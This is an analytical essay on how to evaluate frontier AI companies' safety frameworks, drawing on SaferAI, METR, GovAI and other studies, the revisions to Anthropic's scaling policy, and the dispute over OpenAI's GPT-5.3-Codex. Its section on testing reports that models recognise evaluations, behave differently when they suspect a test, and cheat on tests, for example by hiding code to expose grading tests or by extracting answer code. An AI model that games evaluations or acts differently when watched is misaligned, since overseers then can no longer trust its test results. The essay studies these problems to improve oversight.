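The bottom row shows what a company would score if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had put in writing. That score is 54%, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful result, because a company can't easily argue that a firmer promise is impossible when a competitor has already made one. But some of the best commitments may have been easy to make. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), and a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model can promise a lot without having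 to do much.

The gap between the median (20%) and the best combination (75%) is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy governance practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, whereas good ways to measure the risk from frontier AI may not exist yet.

Companies keep most discretion over the decisions that matter most. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but no company scored above 50% for a clear, binding promise to stop when its safeguards fall short. xAI, one of the four that reached 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Most frameworks were much better at describing how the company would decide on a release, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. A reader can therefore often find out who will decide on a release, but not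 what evidence would require them to reject it.

The scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept, were worse. Stelling and colleagues' example of a good limit is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored highest at 22%, while OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%. xAI gave a figure for severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no company said how likely such an outcome could be before it became unacceptable. If a year passes without an attack, outsiders can't tell whether xAI ran a risk of 1% or 20%, or whether it would have considered either too high.

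A company that gives no probabilities still needs to define the risk it will tolerate. It might fairly object that such numbers would be false precision, since nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened, but it can still describe the outcomes it means to prevent. Meta scored 75% on one of the tolerance criteria without giving any probabilities. It described specific catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, so two readers could at least agree on whether a given event was on its list.

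The study has several limits as a test of clarity. The researchers scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could earn a high mark for precise thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

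More important, an overall score mixes clarity with coverage. Cohere came last partly because its framework covers so little, but the company states plainly that the framework excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating models, and explains why. To find out whether a particular promise is clear, an assessor has to look at the score for the relevant criterion and the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic's 34%, at the top of the table, is also out of date because it is for version 2.2 of the company's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that drops its promise to meet its safety standards whatever its competitors do. Some of the changes since version 2.2 would not lower the score. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, but Anthropic now promises that people who review its risk reports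 may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

### What the wording lets people do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's text would let particular people do. It borrows the concept of an affordance, which is roughly an action that an object makes possible for someone. In the paper's version, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

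They applied these terms to the clauses about three decision-makers: OpenAI's chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework with MIT's catalogue of 24 types of AI risk. They found that the framework requests some evaluation for three of these types and demands it for none. It allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations, or to decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board committee may reverse a decision but is not required to. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any safety practice.

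It is useful to ask who can do what, because a detailed description of a committee can hide how little power it has. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory group and the same score for having a board committee. Coggins and colleagues found that the group cannot stop a release and the committee is not required to. Both assessments are correct. The clause that lets the chief executive decide alone is one of the clearest in the document, but its problem is adequacy, which better wording would not fix.

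Coggins and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that OpenAI guarantees nothing. One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of every voluntary policy, so by this reasoning no wording could amount to a demand, and a promise to halt development would be worth no more than a promise to consider it. They also apply the argument inconsistently, since they find that the same PDF "refuses" to let the advisory group block the chief executive.

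Their claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with "Medium" dangerous abilities is also overstated. OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. Dropping them seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, before this version of the framework existed.

An assessor could use the method without the argument about the PDF. They would treat the text as if it were binding and list what each person it names must, may and may not do.

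*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help the grader. The criteria fall under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. To grade a framework's credibility, for instance, a grader asks whether there is a clear causal path from the company's measures to an acceptable level of risk, whether evidence supports it, and whether experts find it believable.

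Most of this grading concerns adequacy. A generous grader could fill in the gaps in a vague framework and give it a B, while a strict grader could give it a D for the same gaps. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish the six grades, and that the rubric weights every criterion equally. The 65 criteria in the SaferAI study are narrower, which helps because two people are more likely to agree on whether a company has stated how often it will test its models than on whether its framework is "robust".

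A Delphi study, one of the rubric's suggested procedures, would be a good test of clarity, although it was proposed for a different purpose. Experts grade a framework separately, discuss their reasons, and then grade it again. The second round gives more reliable grades, but the first shows how far careful readers disagree before they talk to each other. If one expert gives a passage an A and another gives it a D, the passage is probably unclear, even if they later agree. Stelling and colleagues reviewed and revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so their final figures don't show how much they disagreed at first.

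### How Anthropic redefined its automated research threshold

A threshold can be unclear even when the company keeps trying to define it. Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a public log of policy changes on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

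Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of the whole policy, sets a threshold that a model crosses when it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean that AI systems would double the pace at which capabilities improve, but others could take it to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. Doubling productivity may not double the pace of improvement, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

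Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) settled that question in favor of capabilities and set out two ways to cross the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend could lead to even faster progress.

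A footnote explains what "twice as fast" means. If, in an ordinary year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. In version 3.4, Anthropic added the condition that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. It also changed the last condition to require that the trend seem "likely" to lead to faster progress. Before, it was enough that the trend could do so. According to the changelog, people had asked whether a model would cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI, and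 Anthropic answered no. Anthropic admits in the same entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The table uses invented cases to show the effect of these changes. In each case, the gain was ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, which was also the fastest pace before AI contributed significantly. Unless otherwise stated, the models cannot replace Anthropic's researchers.

| Case | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
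|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, but capabilities improve only slightly faster | Depends on the reading | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Progress stays at 9 times a year, but would have fallen to 3 times without AI | Probably not crossed | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |
| AI raises progress from 9 times to 81 times a year | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Models could replace all the researchers at an acceptable cost, but progress has not sped up yet | Unclear | Crossed | Crossed |

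The April revision made the threshold clearer by removing the ambiguity about productivity, and it added a second way to cross. But it also made the threshold harder to check, because it replaced a fixed historical period with a comparison to a world without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The July revision clarifies the text and partly fixes this problem by adding a comparison with the past. It also weakens the commitment by making the threshold harder to cross, as the second row shows.

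A reasonable defense is that Anthropic meant the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But Anthropic also warns in the same policy that at this threshold AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its own risk assessments. That would be a reason for stronger precautions even if overall progress were steady.

A later crossing matters because this threshold defines the "highly capable" models that can trigger an outside review. At this threshold, Anthropic also promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead over its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

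Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", and Stelling and colleagues list this among several changes that the company made without a clear justification. They also found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025. Anthropic's July changelog entry at least gives a reason that outsiders can dispute, but it does not say whether any existing model had crossed the threshold under the April wording and no longer did, which would be more useful to an assessor.

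A company can also weaken a promise without making it less clear. Before July, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, which is just as clear but easier to do.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the framework (Fortune, 2026). But in the system card, the document describing a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was treating it as High anyway.

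The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, and that its tests had found no such autonomy. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (Intelligibberish, 2026) describes both positions. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

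The argument depends on two tables in OpenAI's framework. The first has a row for High cybersecurity, where the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. Autonomy appears in the risks column, where OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The second table has a row for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause one of the High-level threats. In that row, OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical abilities in any of the categories it tracks.

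The Midas Project reads the commitment as requiring safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. The list of those safeguards has no exception for models that lack autonomy, and the response in the other table also depends only on a High rating.

OpenAI reads each safeguard as a response to a risk in the neighboring column. If that risk exists only in models with long-range autonomy, other models do not need the safeguard. Similarly, the row about autonomy would apply only to models that have autonomy.

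Outside testing gives some support to the factual part of OpenAI's defense, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a test of hacking ability, the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It did much better on short tasks, scoring 86% in network security, but it repeatedly lost track of longer plans. These results don't show which reading of the framework is right.

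For the cybersecurity row, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several ways to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and one is to show that the model cannot act autonomously. Accepting this as a way to meet the requirement would make little sense if models without autonomy were already exempt. But the same passage suggests that OpenAI could have complied fairly easily by writing a report that relied on its autonomy tests, so it may have been missing a report more than a safeguard.

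OpenAI's reading is stronger for the row about autonomy. Taken literally, that row would require a misalignment report for every model rated High in any tracked category. OpenAI was already treating several recent models as High in biology, so either these reports had been required for some time or OpenAI never meant the row to apply so widely.

The Midas Project's reading of the cybersecurity row, even if correct, does not show that the public release broke the framework. The row requires protection against misalignment for large-scale *internal* deployment, so an evaluator would have to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, and the framework does not define "large-scale". It is also debatable whether a model that OpenAI treats as High as a precaution "has" High capability.

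OpenAI has called the wording ambiguous. Stating the autonomy condition next to the safeguard would have prevented most of the dispute. Under the current wording, a California official trying to enforce Senate Bill 53 would have to choose between the two readings before using any test result to judge whether OpenAI had complied.

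## Is there a plausible account of how keeping the commitments would prevent harm?

A commitment can be clear and still do nothing to prevent harm. Even if OpenAI rewrote its cybersecurity row so that nobody could dispute what it required, an assessor would still have to ask why meeting the requirement should make harm less likely.

Frameworks mostly contain promises, with little of the reasoning that connects them. An assessor therefore has to draft the theory of change from the documents, as the researchers in Glasgow did. The chain below is such a reconstruction for a typical if-then commitment, and no company has endorsed it.

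### The chain behind an if-then commitment

1. **Tests reveal a dangerous capability.** This assumes that testers bring out everything the model can do before anyone misuses it. An evaluator could train a model to hide a known ability and see whether the company's testers find it.
2. **The company compares the result with a threshold and declares that the model has crossed it.** This assumes that the threshold is low enough to give some warning and that the people who decide are candid. Independent reviewers could judge the same results, and later incidents might involve models that the company had placed below the threshold.
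3. **Safeguards are ready.** This assumes that the company can build them between the first warning and the release. Dated records would show whether it did.
4. **The safeguards work.** This assumes that attackers cannot get around them cheaply. Outsiders could attack them with realistic amounts of time and money, and the company's records of misuse would help too.
5. **If the safeguards are missing or too weak, the company holds back.** This assumes that it notices the problem and will bear the cost. The best evidence would be a release that somebody at the company proposed and somebody else stopped.
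6. **Total risk falls.** This assumes that other developers do not supply the same danger. An evaluator would look at which comparable models were available at the time and what competitors did next.

In 2025, companies completed some of the steps in this chain when they put stronger protections on new models as a precaution. The steps with the most evidence against them are testing and the reduction in total risk.

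### Do tests show what a model can do?

Newer models often recognize tests, and some cheat on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as summarized in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

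A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

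Anthropic's own audits also suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, signals inside the model connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell how to adjust the results without knowing the direction of the effect.

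*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. So an assessor can't simply assume that a model will look safer than it is when it knows it is being tested, and discount every result for that reason.

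Most of these findings are about how models behave, while most thresholds are about what models can do. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a test of whether it sabotages research will be misleading. Testers can misjudge whether a model can help make a pathogen if it hides its ability or they fail to bring it out, but none of the findings above shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. The findings matter most for thresholds about misalignment, where testers are already cautious. AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage attempts by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's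 alignment without substantial further experiments.

Cheating is a more direct problem for capability thresholds. METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted runs with cheating.

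| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a framework had set its threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the rule for counting cheats. There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may still be able to, and cheating takes some skill.

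METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. This seems a sensible judgment about a model well short of the threshold. But the company most needs an answer when a model is close to the threshold, and this kind of evidence would be much less help then.

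METR also found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Because a company could interpret almost any result as reassuring, an assessor should ask it to state before testing which results would raise its estimate of the risk and which would lower it.

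One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with a deployed model, with identifying details removed, to simulate the release of a new one. This should measure everyday behavior more accurately. It is probably less useful for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because few ordinary users make requests that would reveal that ability.

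### Are the safeguards ready, and do they work?

Companies can't easily promise to be ready, because they don't know what they will need. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

The clearest gap is in protection against theft by governments. Companies use a security scale from RAND, an American research organization. The scale's fourth level is meant to stop state-level thieves from taking a model's weights. Anthropic's earlier policy called for roughly this level of security for more capable models. According to GovAI, the company has since concluded that meeting some of its old commitments on its own would be prohibitively costly, and the fourth level now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry.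 Anthropic's policy therefore no longer contains an unconditional promise to have this safeguard ready.

Safeguards against misuse have improved more visibly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

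Whether several hours is enough depends on the attacker. That delay might stop a novice who gives up after an evening, and the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's policy concerns people with basic technical training. It would not stop a patient expert, and once an expert publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it until the company blocks it. An evaluator should therefore measure both how long an attacker takes to find a jailbreak and how quickly the company blocks it.

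### What if only one company holds back?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 largely because of doubts about the last link. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some additional promises that depend on what its competitors do. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

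The argument mixes a modest claim, that one company's pause might barely lower total risk, with a much stronger one, that the pause might raise it. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 9.6%. If one company stops and the others carry on unchanged, it falls to 7.8%. For the pause to increase total risk, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 2% to more than 2.5%. That could happen if they rushed to win the paused company's customers, or if they had been relying on its safety research. Anyone making the stronger claim needs evidence of such effects, not just evidence that competitors would continue.

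The claim that keeping the commitments would prevent harm is more plausible for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help making a weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest protections, so withholding one model achieves little if an equally capable one is available elsewhere. But a company can remove the risk that its own model will sabotage its research by not building that model, whatever its competitors do.

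Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. Oddly, this is its firmest commitment, even though its argument for following competitors is strongest here, because an attacker could turn to one of them. This is probably because those protections already exist and keeping them is much less of a burden than a pause.

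GovAI largely accepts the collective-action argument but gives the main reply to it, which is that a pause does more than remove one company's models from the market. Because a pause would be expensive, it would be a credible signal that the company believed its own warnings, and it might push others to solve the collective problem. GovAI doubts that a risk report calling the danger unacceptable but justifying a release anyway would have the same effect. It also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. GovAI argues that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

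The main question is whether competitors would respond to a pause. Anthropic treats their behavior as mostly fixed, while the critics think a pause could change it. A statement by OpenAI in September 2026 gives the critics a little support. The company said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A company that believes this might welcome a competitor's pause as a reason to slow down. But it might also see a chance to get ahead, since making a public statement is much easier than accepting a delay.

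It is unclear how much the old promise was worth. GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. On that view, the rewrite mostly made the policy more honest. But even a promise that a company would probably break can make it hesitate, because breaking it in public is embarrassing, and GovAI considers losing that deterrent a real loss.

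### How likely is the whole chain?

A chain can be unlikely to hold even if each link is likely to hold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

That estimate is too pessimistic, because a company does not need both good safeguards and a pause. The pause is a backup for when the safeguards are not ready or do not work. The chance that they are ready and work is 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If the company pauses in 80% of the remaining cases, it keeps the danger under control 93% of the time. If each of the other three links (testing, the decision about the threshold, and the fall in total risk) also has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain holds is 48%.

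But this assumes that the backup is just as reliable when the safeguards have failed. A company too rushed to build good safeguards is probably also too rushed to hold back, and a company that wrongly thinks its safeguards work has no reason to hold back. If it never held back in those cases, the chance that the whole chain works would fall to 33%.

Strengthening one link can also weaken another. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Suppose a stricter promise makes the company certain to hold back when its safeguards fail, but lowers the chance that it declares the threshold crossed from 80% to 60%. The chance that the whole chain holds then falls from 48% to 38%. An assessor who looked only at the promise to hold back would call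 the change an improvement.

Each link can work partially. A safeguard that stops most novices is useful even if experts can get past it, and a chain with a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe may be well worth the effort. On the current evidence, the theory seems reasonably plausible for misuse by people with little skill, because companies have built safeguards against it and outsiders have tested them. It is much less plausible for theft by governments, where the safeguards may not exist in time, or for dangers whose prevention depends on a company halting development while its competitors continue.

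### Other ways a framework could reduce harm

A framework might do some good even if no threshold ever stopped a release. It could give the company's staff a public goal that pushes them to build safeguards they would otherwise put off. It could also set an example for competitors or serve as a draft for legislation. An evaluator would have to measure different things in each case.

| Theory | What to measure | What would count against it |
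|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | When safeguards were finished, and how many people worked on them, before and after the company set the goal | Staff had already planned and funded the same work |
| Example to competitors | Changes in what competitors do, as well as in what they publish | Competitors copy the wording but not the practice |
| Draft for law | Which practices became legal duties, and whether officials enforce them | The law requires a framework but lets the company decide what is in it |

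Anthropic considers the forcing function one of its policy's past successes, and its new Roadmap is meant to preserve it. Some of the Roadmap's goals are specific enough to test. One is for Anthropic's internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programs combined. An evaluator could compare what the two groups find, provided that both attacked the same safeguards for a similar amount of time. Anthropic also promises to grade its own progress openly, which is useful, but a company that chooses its own goals and grades itself can set easy goals and grade leniently.

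Some evidence suggests that frameworks set an example for other companies. GovAI says that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the Seoul signatories had also promised to publish frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced them. Its example could also weaken safety commitments if competitors follow its February changes and drop some of their own.

Influence on the law is the easiest of these effects to see. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is good evidence that the frameworks changed what governments require, but not yet good evidence that the requirements reduce harm. When a law makes companies follow their own frameworks, vague wording in the frameworks also makes the legal requirements vague, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

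These theories call for different kinds of promises. A forcing function works best with goals that staff can reach with effort, because people tend to ignore impossible goals. A draft for law should describe what safety would require, even if no company could do it alone. Anthropic's old policy used one set of commitments for both purposes. The new version puts the goals that Anthropic considers "ambitious, yet achievable" in the Roadmap and the more demanding measures in its recommendations for the industry. That makes the policy easier to evaluate, as long as Anthropic says in advance which effects it expects from each part. Otherwise, it could cite a new law as evidence that the policy worked when its safeguards are late, or cite its safeguards when no law passes.

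### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Even with a sound theory, an evaluator would struggle to show that frameworks had reduced harm. Ideally, they would compare many companies with frameworks to many similar companies without them. METR found only twelve companies with frameworks, and they include nearly all the leading developers. Companies without frameworks are mostly smaller or less advanced, so any difference in safety records between the two groups might have nothing to do with the frameworks.

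The theory that frameworks set an example makes the comparison even harder. If a company without a framework copies the safeguards of a competitor that has one, the two will look alike. An evaluator comparing them would conclude that the framework had no effect, when it had influenced both companies.

Comparing the same company before and after it adopted a framework avoids some of these problems but creates others. The company's models become more capable every few months, governments pass new laws, and incidents elsewhere make executives more careful. If Anthropic's safeguards improved after September 2023, the cause could have been its policy or any of these other changes.

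The harms are rare or have never happened, so their absence is weak evidence that a framework works. Suppose a framework halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be an enormous success. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with the framework and 82% without it. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the framework worked should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Reaching 95% confidence would take almost 300 such years. These numbers are invented too, but no realistic ones would make the wait short enough to be useful.

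Evaluators can learn more from frequent events, such as blocked misuse attempts, jailbreaks found by testers, and delayed releases. But a rise in blocked attempts could mean that the safeguard had improved, that more people were attacking it, or that it had started blocking innocent requests. Near misses help most when the company investigates each one to find out which step in the causal chain failed.

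The most practical design is probably a set of detailed case studies, which Brunner and colleagues recommended in Glasgow. An evaluator could take a single decision, such as the 2025 decision to put stronger protections on a new model, and trace how it came about. If engineers began the work after the company adopted its policy, cited the policy when they asked for staff, and finished because a release depended on it, the policy probably made a difference. If they had already planned the same protections because customers or governments wanted them, it probably didn't. Interviews alone would not settle this, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, so the evaluator would also need the company's plans and budgets from before the decision.

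## What evidence exists, and who is allowed to see it?

Companies rarely show outsiders their plans and budgets from before a decision, so the third condition, the availability of data, depends mostly on access.

### Three levels of access

| Level | Examples | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Frameworks, system cards, redacted risk reports | Whether the company published what it promised, and whether its stated argument holds together |
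| Material for reviewers or regulators | Full risk reports, unreleased models, answers to questions | Whether the redactions hide anything important, and whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions |
| Staff records | Logs, internal messages, plans, budgets | Whether staff followed the policy from day to day, and why they made a decision |

A single document can involve all three levels. Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports on schedule. Anthropic also promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in those reports, or to report noteworthy changes. If engineers switched off a monitoring system for a week and nobody wrote it up, neither the public report nor the full version would show the lapse, and someone would have to search the logs to find it.

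Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Outsiders can look for gaps in this argument, but they have to take some of the evidence on trust. They also don't know the name of one of the models, which Anthropic calls "Model 2".

Reviewers see more evidence than the public does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which is about Anthropic's February risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The exchange seems to have had some effect, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report.

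METR also ran an exercise with several companies in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what it could disclose. The public report could therefore draw general conclusions from evidence that its readers could not inspect.

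### What do the White House scores mean?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of what public documents can settle. It covers the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The study splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each.

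A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used information available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

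The paper's results section gives that last average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores. Weight security had three indicators, so the maximum total for the 16 companies was 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Google and Amazon must have met one each, since they scored above zero but below the leaders. The total is therefore 8 out of 48, or 16.7%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to show compliance, so the 11 zeros don't show that those companies broke their promise to protect their models. The companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments, and it wasn't this one. A company that published nothing about its security would score zero whether that security was excellent or nonexistent. Some of the 11 also largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues say the commitment seems inappropriate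 for such companies.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies with no audio or image models received full credit by default. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 83.9%. Meta received its point for child protection because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps regardless of what else a company was doing.

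The 53% is roughly the share of commitments for which companies had published adequate evidence. The share they kept could be higher or lower. This makes the study more useful for an evaluability assessment, because a zero shows where the public can't currently evaluate compliance. An assessor should record it as "no public evidence" and then ask whether anyone else has seen the evidence.

Unclear wording also affected the scores. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and disagreed on 117, about a quarter, before the whole team settled the differences. The researchers name ambiguity in the commitments as a main cause. "Empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, could refer to budgets or to the authority to stop a launch. The researchers had to choose what would count, and a company could reasonably say it had promised something else.

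Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, but not to withhold all information about it. For each of the three indicators, public documents showed that at least one company met it. Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft each described a secure research environment with access controls. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

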